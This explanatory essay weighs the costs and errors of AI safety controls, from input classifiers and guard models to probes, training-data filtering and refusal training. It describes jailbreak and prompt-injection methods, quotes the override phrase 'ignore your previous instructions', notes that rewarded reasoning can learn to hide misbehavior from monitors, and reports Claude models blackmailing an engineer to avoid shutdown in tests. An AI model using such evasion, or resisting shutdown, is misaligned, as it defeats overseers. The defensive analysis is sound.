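# The Economics of Where to Place Safety Controls in a Deployed AI System

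## The places where a deployed AI system can be controlled, and what a control costs

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, which lets it answer questions. A deployed AI system consists of a language model, the app or website people use to reach it, the servers it runs on, and any other software it can operate. Most people use these systems for ordinary work, but a few want help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network. The companies that provide the systems try to prevent this with safety controls, which are any mechanisms that stop, change or redirect a harmful use.

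A company can control a deployed AI system by checking requests before the model answers them, restricting the model itself, reading the model's internal activity while it runs, or checking its answers. Each control requires computing power and engineering work, adds waiting time, and turns away some legitimate users, and none catches everything. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run several at once, so that one can catch what another misses (engineers call this defense in depth). A company with a limited budget has to decide which to pay for.

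### One request from start to finish

Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant built on a model that it rents from an AI developer through a cloud provider. A user pastes in the code of a login page and types, "Find the security holes in this page and test them." Either the page's owner or an intruder might well send that request.

The application handles the request first. It adds the company's instructions to the user's words, and often earlier messages or documents. Microsoft, which rents out models through its cloud, wants an application's safety system to inspect all of this text, along with whatever passes through plugins and data connectors, because the user's words may be only a small part of what reaches the model.

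The next control is the input check, which screens the request before the model answers it. It is usually a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, such as a spam filter. Some companies use a guard model for this, a separate language model trained to label requests or answers as allowed or not. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) examines a set-up in which an external guard scores each request before the main model starts and can also score the answer before delivery.

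The software company must decide whether the main model waits for the result of the input check. By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) starts the check and the model together. This keeps the delay short, but the model may have used computing power or operated a tool before the check flags the input. Running the check first prevents both but makes every legitimate user wait. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends running the check first when starting the main model would be too expensive or risky.

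Before the model processes a request, software splits the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an English token is about three-quarters of a word, so a 75-word request is roughly 100 tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms these lists step by step. It does this by multiplying them by numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every request. The results, called activations, change with each request. For example, if a weight is 0.5, an input of 4 gives an activation of 2. If the next user's request produces an input of 6 at the same point, the activation is 3.

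A developer can place a control in a model's weights or apply one to its activations. A weight-level control is a restriction built into the model by choosing its training data or training its behavior, for instance by training it to decline requests for working attack code. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses one. The probe turns the activations from a layer in the middle of the model into a single score, and the system can step in if the score is high enough. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own computation. Having a second model of similar ability read every conversation could double the computing bill.

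The model then generates its answer one token at a time, basing each token on all the text before it. An output check evaluates the model's text or proposed actions, during or after generation. Checking only the complete answer increases time to first token, the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer, because the user sees nothing until the whole answer is generated and approved. If the check runs while the answer is displayed, the user may see part of a harmful answer before the check stops it.

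The coding assistant still has to test the login page, which requires a tool, perhaps a scanner that tries out passwords. The model writes a command, the application runs it, and the result returns to the model as text. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers scan at four points: the user's input, the call to the tool, the tool's response and the final output. The tool's response needs scanning because an attacker can plant instructions for the model in a web page or document, a trick known as prompt injection.

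Checks on the conversation alone can miss actions that agents take through tools. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer, so OpenAI tells developers to put a check next to any tool that changes something in the world. The toolkit can also pause so that a person can approve or reject the action. An application can withhold a bad paragraph after the model writes it, but it cannot undo login attempts that a scanner has already made.

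### Who can act at each point

Only a party with access to the weights can retrain the model, and only a party that runs the model can read its activations. For a rented model, those parties are usually the developer and, depending on their arrangement, the cloud provider. The software company in the example can check the model's inputs and outputs and limit its tools. If it instead ran a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, it could apply controls at every point, but it would have to pay for all of them itself.

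A single blocked request can involve all these companies. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from Amazon's cloud business about a model by Anthropic, explains that the model comes with classifiers that block certain requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences. When they block a request, AWS returns what looks technically like a successful response, with "refusal" in one of its fields. The business that built the product has to write software that detects the refusal and handles it. One option is a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. AWS tells its customers to plan for refusals as a primary case.

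Cloud providers also monitor for abuse themselves. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to this model for up to 30 days for automated analysis, except traffic from some exempt customers. Its staff may review flagged traffic, and AWS can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. Because this monitoring happens after the answer has gone out, it adds no delay, but it can only stop an intruder's requests after the one that revealed the intruder. AWS holds the customer responsible for the model's inputs and outputs.

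Microsoft lets businesses set more of the controls themselves, though they need its approval to turn off its standard content filters. A business can leave a gap in these settings by mistake. If it attaches one set of checks to a model and another to an agent that uses the model, the agent's set replaces the model's entirely. Tool calls then go unscanned unless the agent's set includes them.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) proposes in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) that every component should have exactly one accountable party. Its example is a customer-service chatbot that gives away personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection. The model's provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection and for documenting that weakness. The cloud provider is accountable for the isolation between customers that limits the damage, and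 the application's developer for the checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organization that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it could reach. The power to act is not divided as neatly, because a business that finds the model to be the weak point cannot repair it and can only build around it.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

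Many classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score is above a threshold. Suppose the request about the login page scores 0.6. The system blocks it if the threshold is 0.5 and lets it through if the threshold is 0.7. If the page's owner sent the request and the system blocks it, the request is a false positive, meaning a legitimate request that a control blocks or redirects. If an intruder sent it and the system lets it through, that is a miss.

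The owner and the intruder typed the same words, so a classifier given only those words must give both requests the same score, and no threshold can treat both correctly. Harmful and harmless requests are usually not identical, but Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests in cybersecurity closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. Wherever the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, lowering the threshold blocks more of both, and raising it blocks fewer of both. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier or more information, such as proof that the user owns the page.

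Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers deliberately set to trigger on some requests that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone a safety margin. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the controls fail, because a jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier still lands in the margin and is blocked. For Fable 5, the predecessor of the model in the AWS example, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch and expected users to find the extra blocks frustrating.

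The number of users a threshold affects depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. If 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, the base rate is 0.1%. A check that misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of legitimate ones will then stop 9 harmful requests and about 100 legitimate ones. Roughly eleven of every twelve blocked requests are harmless, even though the check makes few mistakes.

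### The expected cost per request

These pieces combine into one sum. The expected cost of a control per request is the computing it uses, plus the cost of the delay it adds, plus the false-positive rate times the cost of a wrongly blocked request, plus the miss rate times the frequency of harmful requests times the harm, plus the cost of building and updating the control spread over all requests. In symbols:

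cost per request = c + d + (1 − π) · f · b + π · m · h + K / N

| Symbol | Meaning | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| c | computing the control uses on one request | running a guard model over the pasted code |
| d | cost of the added delay | programmers wait longer for each answer |
| π | base rate of harmful requests | share of requests that come from intruders |
| f | false-positive rate | share of legitimate requests that the check blocks |
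| b | cost of one wrongly blocked request | a page owner who complains or cancels |
| m | miss rate | share of intruders' requests that get through |
| h | harm from one miss | a break-in, and the company's legal exposure |
| K | cost of building and updating the control | labeled examples, training, tests, repairs |
| N | number of requests that share K | all requests during the control's life |

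The factor (1 − π) appears because only legitimate requests can become false positives. When harmful requests are rare, it is so close to 1 that the version in words can leave it out. With no control, every harmful request gets through, so the total is π · h. A control is worth adding when its total is lower than that.

Some of the symbols depend on judgments. It makes no difference to the user whether a filter blocked the request or the model refused it, so *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts both as false refusals. But b will usually be smaller if a fallback model answers instead. The harm h should include only what the miss adds, because an attacker who gets past the input check may still be refused by the model, or may have been able to get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic similarly proposes scoring jailbreaks partly by how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing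 tools allow.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a content moderation benchmark, uses a shorter version of the formula that leaves out the costs of computing, delay and building. It measures cost in units of one false positive, so λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive (h divided by b). The formula becomes (1 − π) · f + π · λ · m. The cheapest classifier depends on both π and λ, so a ranking by overall accuracy is not enough to decide which one a company should buy.

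The formula also shows where to set the threshold of a single check. Lowering it slightly catches an extra share Δm of the harmful requests and blocks an extra share Δf of the legitimate ones, while computing, delay and building costs stay the same. This is worthwhile as long as π · h · Δm exceeds (1 − π) · b · Δf.

Companies seldom know h or π well, so they approximate the balance with weights. Kramár and colleagues chose their probes' thresholds by giving false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses 5, and false positives on harmless security questions that look like attacks 2. The low weight on those questions makes the probes more likely to flag people who do legitimate security work, and Anthropic's safety margin is no better for them.

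### Costs paid once and costs paid on every request

K is a fixed cost, which the company pays when it builds the control and again at each update, regardless of how many requests arrive. The costs of computing and delay recur with every request, and the losses from false positives and misses also grow with traffic. A weight-level control is an extreme case. Nearly all of its direct cost comes from training, and it needs no separate check afterwards, but its mistakes still recur.

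For checks separate from the main model, the company can choose the mix of setup and running costs. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, classifies input filtering, output moderation and tool guardrails as run-time methods that need no training and are easy to update. That is true of the main model, which stays unchanged, but the classifier that does the filtering may need training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples, without being given the written policy behind the labels. It is fast and cheap to run, but collecting the examples is slow and expensive, and a policy change requires retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as input with each item and reason about it. The company can then change the rules by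 editing the policy text, but checking each item takes more computing and time.

If a trained classifier and a policy-reading model made the same errors, the cheaper choice would depend on the number of requests. The trained classifier has a fixed cost K₁ and a per-request cost c₁, which includes delay, and the policy-reading model has corresponding costs K₂ and c₂. The two cost the same at N = (K₁ − K₂) / (c₂ − c₁) requests. Above that volume the trained classifier is cheaper, and each policy change that requires retraining raises the break-even point. In practice the errors also differ. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, so part of the classifier's fixed cost goes toward a lower f or m.

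The size of N depends on who builds the control. A developer that trains a classifier once can spread the expense over all its customers' traffic, while the maker of the coding assistant can spread it only over its own users' traffic. A small business will therefore often do better to rent a general check than to train one, even if the rented check fits its users less well. Microsoft advises most organizations to start with finished AI products, saying that they require the least expertise and responsibility from the buyer. Microsoft sells such products, but the arithmetic for a company with little traffic supports the same choice.

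## Checking requests before the model answers

An input check needs only the text of the request, so a company can put one in front of any model, including one it rents. The cheapest checks search for forbidden phrases, while the most expensive send the request to a second general-purpose language model and can cost hundreds of times as much to run.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule blocks any request that contains a certain string of characters, such as "ignore your previous instructions." *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes Guard-Chain, a three-stage input check that begins with a set of these rules. The rules took less than a millisecond per request on a CPU, the general-purpose processor found in every server. In one test, they caught 1 of 3,196 attacks. Most of those attacks were harmful requests in plain words that contained none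 of the blocked strings.

Rules also make mistakes that later stages cannot correct. On a second test, with attacks of a more familiar kind, the rules decided 18% of the cases by themselves. Guard-Chain's F1 was 0.91 on this test, while its second stage scored 0.97 when it ran alone. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked requests that really were attacks.)

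Some jailbreaks end in machine-generated gibberish, so another simple rule blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on six open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. The share of everyday requests refused outright rose from less than 3% to between 43% and 45%.

Rules are more useful for unpacking disguised text. Attackers sometimes write a request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) used rules to find and decode this text before a classifier read the request. The decoding step took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a cloud machine with a Tesla T4, a modest data-center GPU, and raised the number of encoded attacks caught from 7 in 100 to all 100.

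### Small classifiers

The next cheapest check is a classifier that counts words and short phrases. The simplest version, a support vector machine (SVM), gives each word or phrase a weight during training, then adds up the weights of those that appear in a request. LightGBM, a more elaborate version, combines many small decision trees.

Majhi and colleagues compared both with two small language models that they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labeled examples. They used nine public collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. For the "familiar" test, the training and test examples came from all nine. For the "unfamiliar" test, they trained the classifiers on four collections and tested them on the other five.

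| Check | Hardware for the timing | Time per request | Familiar attacks caught | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Estimated cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 32-core CPU server | 3.4 ms | 95.5% | 27% | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 32-core CPU server | 49 ms | 95.9% | 26% | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | A100 GPU | 28 ms | 95.5% | 48% | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuned | A100 GPU | 49 ms | 97.1% | 67% | $13.54 |

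A filter running on a CPU was enough for familiar attacks. LightGBM and Gemma each blocked about 2.5% of harmless requests, and Gemma caught only slightly more attacks at five times the cost. All four filters did badly on unfamiliar attacks. The ones that count words missed almost three-quarters of them, because words that never appeared in training barely affect their scores.

Guard-Chain's third stage is a small language model on a GPU, which checks only the requests that LightGBM classifies with low confidence. On the familiar test, only 1.9% of requests reached this stage, and the average time was 33 milliseconds (on the CPU server and A100). On the unfamiliar test, the first two stages missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks, and the third stage reduced the number missed only to 1,910. LightGBM had usually classified the missed attacks as harmless with high confidence, so it did not pass them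 to the third stage.

Majhi and colleagues also report that LightGBM did much better than Gemma on text disguised with misspellings and with digits in place of letters, with an F1 of 0.95 compared to 0.69. However, an appendix to the same paper reports an F1 of about 0.35 for LightGBM on such text. LightGBM may do better than Gemma only if its training data included disguised examples.

Unlike word counts, an embedding model takes account of meaning. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Reflex-Guard uses a small embedding model, with 33 million weights, to turn each request into 384 numbers, which a classifier then scores. The most accurate version caught 95.9% of harmful prompts.

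On the Tesla T4, the embedding took 35 milliseconds and the fastest classifier took another 2. Ahmed and colleagues then timed 100 complete requests. The version with the fastest classifier took 55 milliseconds on average and 42 at the median, but its 99th percentile, the time that only the slowest 1% exceed, was 285. The most accurate version averaged 70 milliseconds, with a 99th percentile of 464. With 100 requests, the 99th percentile depends on only one or two of them, so it is a rough guide to how long the slowest requests take.

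Reflex-Guard was weak against DrAttack, a method that presents a harmful request as part of something innocent, such as a research project. It missed all 60 such attacks at its normal threshold of 0.25 but caught them all at 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold blocked none of 2,000 harmless requests. This is hard to believe, because their accuracy figures imply that the same classifier blocked about 1 in 20 harmless requests at the higher threshold, and lowering a threshold cannot reduce false positives.

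### Guard models

Guard models are usually much larger. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports timings for three of them, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU. It also reports how many harmful prompts each one catches when its threshold is set to block 1% of harmless ones.

| Guard model | Time on an RTX 3090 | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
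|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 50 ms | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74 ms | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 90 ms | 30.4% |

The slowest and largest model was the least accurate. ShieldGemma did well when the harmless prompts were ordinary, but it could not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. The test had 750 harmless prompts, so the 1% threshold depends on seven or eight of them.

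WildGuard did far worse in the tests by Majhi and colleagues. It took 418 milliseconds on an A100, a much more powerful GPU, caught 80% of the familiar attacks and flagged about half of the harmless requests. The extra time probably comes from having the model write out its verdict instead of reading off a single score. The difference in accuracy comes more from the test material, since Llorente-Saguer used direct harmful requests and Majhi and colleagues used mostly jailbreak templates. A small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged none of those jailbreaks, because its list of harms covers dangerous content but not attempts to override a model's instructions. The maker of the coding assistant would therefore learn little from a guard model's published score without testing the model on its own users' requests.

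### General language models as judges

A company can also use a general language model to check each request against a written policy. Ahmed and colleagues put the delay from these checks, and from filters that run in the cloud, at 250 to 900 milliseconds, but they don't name the hardware.

Larger judges take longer. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tested a set of "firewalls" in which a model with 32 billion weights checks an agent's inputs, data and outputs. The model needed more than 60 gigabytes of GPU memory, which requires an A100-class GPU, and added 2.8 seconds per request. Only 2.5% of attacks got through, but the firewalls also removed information the agent needed, and it completed none of its legitimate tasks.

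The main model can also check requests itself. Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Defend, which makes the model consider whether a request is harmful before answering. On A6000 GPUs, this added about one second to the 12.5 seconds that Llama 3.1 8B normally took. Mistral 7B went from answering 28% of unsafe questions to answering 1%, but its rate of outright refusal for harmless questions with alarming words rose from 0.4% to 81%.

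### Servers and rented filters

The dollar figures from Majhi and colleagues are best read as lower limits, because the researchers assume the server is always busy and combine speeds measured on powerful machines with Amazon's December 2025 prices for smaller ones. By the same method, WildGuard with its written verdicts costs about $141 per million requests.

A small company's server would be idle most of the time. The GPU server in the estimate for Gemma costs $1.006 an hour, or about $734 a month if it runs continuously, and the CPU server costs about $147 a month. If the coding assistant receives a million requests a month, the GPU server costs 73 cents per thousand requests, over 50 times the estimate in the table.

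Renting a filter from a cloud provider avoids paying for an idle server, but each request then has to travel to the provider and back. This takes 30 to 90 milliseconds according to Majhi and colleagues, and 100 to 300 milliseconds according to Ahmed and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues add that users' text leaves the company's own systems.

### Running the check first or alongside the model

Suppose the check takes g milliseconds and the model takes t milliseconds to produce its first token. If the check runs first, the user sees the first token after g + t milliseconds, so the check adds a delay of g. If both start together and the application withholds the answer until the check finishes, the added delay is g − t, or nothing if the check finishes before the model produces its first token.

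For a model that needs 200 milliseconds, the measured times give these results:

| Check | Hardware | Added delay if it runs first | Added delay if it runs alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 32-core CPU server | 3 ms | 0 |
| Reflex-Guard with LightGBM, average time | Tesla T4 | 55 ms | 0 |
| Reflex-Guard with LightGBM, 99th percentile | Tesla T4 | 285 ms | 85 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | RTX 3090 | 74 ms | 0 |
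| WildGuard with a written verdict | A100 | 418 ms | 218 ms |

Most users would not notice a fast check that runs alongside the model, but some still have to wait on the slowest requests. The calculation also assumes that the check has its own hardware. If it shares a GPU with the main model, each slows the other down.

Running checks at the same time delays the answer only as long as the slowest check takes, rather than the sum of all their times. A company can therefore run a second guard model alongside the first without adding delay, provided the second is no slower, although it still pays for the extra computing.

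### What an early block saves

When a check runs first and blocks a request, the main model doesn't generate an answer. Das and Fioretto timed this with an agent that handles insurance matters. Without a guard, an answer took 6.03 seconds on average. With Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion weights, an allowed request took 6.41 seconds, 0.38 more than without a guard, while a blocked one ended after about 0.5 seconds, saving about 5.5.

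Attacks are rare, as Das and Fioretto point out, so a guard's effect on total time depends mostly on the requests it allows. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a guard that blocks exactly those 10 saves 55 seconds but adds more than an hour. The time saved would equal the time added only if about 6.4% of all requests were harmful and blocked. The guard saves even less if the main model would have refused some of the harmful requests itself, because refusals are short and quick to generate.

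A very fast check can save more computing time than it uses, even at this base rate. The SVM would need 34 seconds on its CPU server to check all 10,000 requests, and it would save nearly a minute of generation by catching 9 or 10 of the harmful ones. It would also block roughly 290 legitimate requests, which saves computing too, but a company should not count that saving as a gain.

Running the check alongside the model gives up part of the saving. In the insurance example, this would waste about half a second of the model's work on each blocked request but spare every legitimate user up to 0.38 seconds of waiting. When attacks are rare, that is worthwhile for an assistant that only writes text. An agent that might use a tool within that half second should still wait for the check to finish.

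### Defenses that change the prompt

Some defenses add text to the request, or rewrite it, and leave the decision to the main model. They need no classifier, and any company that writes its own instructions for a rented model can use them. Zhang and colleagues measured their running costs on everyday requests, using a server with A6000 GPUs. These are the averages per request for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defense | Input tokens | Output tokens | Delay | Energy |
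|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 s | 3,005 J |
| Self-Reminder (adds a reminder to answer responsibly) | 108 | 455 | 11.3 s | 2,768 J |
| PriorityGoal (adds long instructions to put safety first) | 811 | 493 | 12.4 s | 3,092 J |
| Intention Analysis (has the model work out the user's aim first) | 579 | 634 | 16.4 s | 3,868 J |
| SmoothLLM (runs the model on several altered copies of the request) | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 s | 17,883 J |

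The delay depends on the number of output tokens, because a model can process all the input tokens together but has to generate output one token at a time. PriorityGoal therefore made the input twelve times as long with almost no effect on delay or energy use, while SmoothLLM multiplied both by about six. A company that pays by the token would still pay for PriorityGoal's 744 extra input tokens on every request, harmful or not.

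Defenses that added cost did not reliably improve safety. Llama answered 7.5% of unsafe questions without a defense, 7.0% with SmoothLLM and 25.6% with PriorityGoal, although PriorityGoal was the best defense on a different model. SmoothLLM is meant for jailbreaks with gibberish attached, and these questions were in plain language. Self-Reminder lowered the figure to 3.0% and Intention Analysis to 2.0%.

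All four defenses made the model worse at ordinary work. Llama solved 81% of a set of school math problems without a defense, 62% with Intention Analysis, 48% with Self-Reminder and 8% with PriorityGoal. The formula for the expected cost per request omits this loss, but a company could count it as part of b, the cost of a wrongly blocked request, since a user who gets a wrong answer is no better off than one who gets a refusal.

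### What the request leaves open

An input check has to predict how the model will answer. The same request can lead to a harmful answer from one model and a refusal from another, and the answer also depends heavily on what else the model can see. Das and Fioretto give the example of an AI agent that holds a person's medical and insurance records. It should give policy details to an insurance agent handling a claim, but not information meant for the person's doctor. A list of forbidden topics doesn't account for who is asking or what the AI agent would reveal, and whether a question is acceptable depends on both.

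Llama Guard 4 failed at this task even with the privacy rules in its instructions. On single requests, it stopped every attack but blocked 76% of the legitimate requests. In longer conversations, it missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation. Das and Fioretto propose an activation probe instead.

An attacker can also spread a harmful aim over several messages. Majhi and colleagues built 500 conversations that start with an academic question and reach an openly harmful request in the fifth message. In 71% of them, the SVM raised its first alarm only at the fifth message, after the model would already have answered four times. LightGBM usually raised one by the second message, but the conversations followed fixed templates with recognizable wording, which a real attacker could vary.

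In a mosaic attack, the attacker splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones and combines the answers. A check that examines one request at a time can stop this only by blocking questions that it should allow. Even a control that judges the answer along with the request needs access to the earlier answers to detect the attack.

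## Building restrictions into the model's weights

Weight-level controls are meant to produce a model that lacks the answers to forbidden questions or refuses to give them. An attacker who splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts can get past an input check, but gains little from such a model.

A developer trains a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights using a much smaller set of examples, or feedback on the model's answers, to shape its behavior. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model and delete that part later.

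### Removing dangerous material from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on biology relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this search. A small classifier read the rest and removed those that scored above a threshold. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. It caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

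The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the "mixed" model in the table, they applied the strict filter to the first 500 billion tokens and added the classifier for the last 50 billion.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
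| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models had to rate each answer separately, they scored about 25% on the biology tests, roughly what guessing would give. They did better when they could compare the options, possibly because wrong answers are sometimes easy to spot without knowing the subject. Their general ability hardly changed, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

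The most computationally demanding version of the filter needed only 0.83% as many calculations as training one model. However, filtering took 80 H100 GPUs about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 used for training. The share is higher in GPU-hours perhaps because the word search and the small classifier left much of the GPUs' capacity unused. A developer can reuse the filtered data for later models, and the filter adds nothing to the cost of a request.

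Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. An assistant with a web search tool could therefore find much of what its training left out, though a person could also search the web without the model's help.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be toxic or willing to help with something harmful without such knowledge.

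### Moonshot's attempt to filter out hacking

Knowledge of hacking may be harder to filter out of a model than knowledge of biology, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can now download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released model solved 81%.

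The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that both models use the same pretrained base and differ mainly in post-training. If so, the cuts probably did not remove whatever the base model had already learned about hacking. The released model also remained strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on a coding test where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%.

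The cuts prevent less harm than the 9.5-point drop suggests. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival model with downloadable weights, solved 85.7% of the tasks in Moonshot's test. For an attacker who can use either model, the cuts lowered the best available score by only 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes when the model uses it. The developer collects harmful questions, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model also refuses similar questions it has not seen. The developer can also train the model to reason about a request before answering, for instance by checking the request against a written policy. Once the model has learned the policy, the text doesn't have to be included with every request, but the model still has to generate the reasoning each time.

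In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what this training does to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They trained three models, each with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. Another, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about each question. Training one model on eight H200 GPUs took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain, or at most two GPU-hours.

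The researchers then asked 1,000 new harmful questions. They also tested the models on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 60.4% | 58.6% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 35.4% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 30.8% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek32B | None | 50.7% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 6.3% | 40.4% |
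| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 42.1% | 54.6% |
| LIMO32B | None | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 1.2% | 34.9% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 30.5% | 41.4% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the three models lost all the science ability that their reasoning training had added. The ordinary model they all descend from scored 40.4% on GPQA. With SafeChain, LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer.

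Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), a later paper on how to avoid it, defines the tax as J(θ₀) − J(θ) whenever that difference is positive, where J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards. For s1.1-32B, the average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain, a tax of 7.1 points, and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal, a tax of 30.9. SafeChain halved the harmful answers, while DirectRefusal removed nearly all of them but left the average score 23.8 points lower than SafeChain did.

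These losses can exceed those from an external check. The fine-tuned Gemma filter that Majhi and colleagues tested blocked about 25 of every 1,000 harmless requests. Training s1.1-32B on SafeChain made it fail about 71 more of every 1,000 hard questions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a blocked request, the filter does less harm in a product that handles mostly hard problems. For easier work, the loss of accuracy from training may be much smaller.

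*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that later remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss. Some researchers write better training examples, while others change the training method. One such method, described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that meet verifiable criteria.

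A model can also reason well and refuse reliably. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three most resistant to attack were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The size of the tax therefore seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains the model, and a company choosing between models should measure their safety and ability.

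### The cost of reasoning about a policy

A trained refusal adds nothing to the cost of a request, but reasoning about a policy adds both cost and delay. A hundred tokens of reasoning would make an average answer about a fifth more expensive to generate. They would also add 2.5 seconds at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, about 25 milliseconds per token. WildGuard, the slowest guard model in the earlier comparison, took only 0.4 seconds to generate its verdict, though it ran on a faster GPU.

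Most requests are harmless, so a developer can spend less on compute by training the model to reason at length only when a request looks suspicious. Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself is riskier, because it can teach the model to hide signs of misbehavior from a monitor that reads the reasoning.

### Whether the training carries over to new situations

Safety training uses a limited set of examples, so its value depends on how the model behaves in situations they don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had misbehaved, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Training on examples of good behavior reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%. When the same examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the behavior, the rate fell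 to 3%.

The content of the examples mattered more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which an AI advises people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. Training on the similar scenarios improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A company that judges a model by a single published safety test could easily mistake this kind of improvement for a general one.

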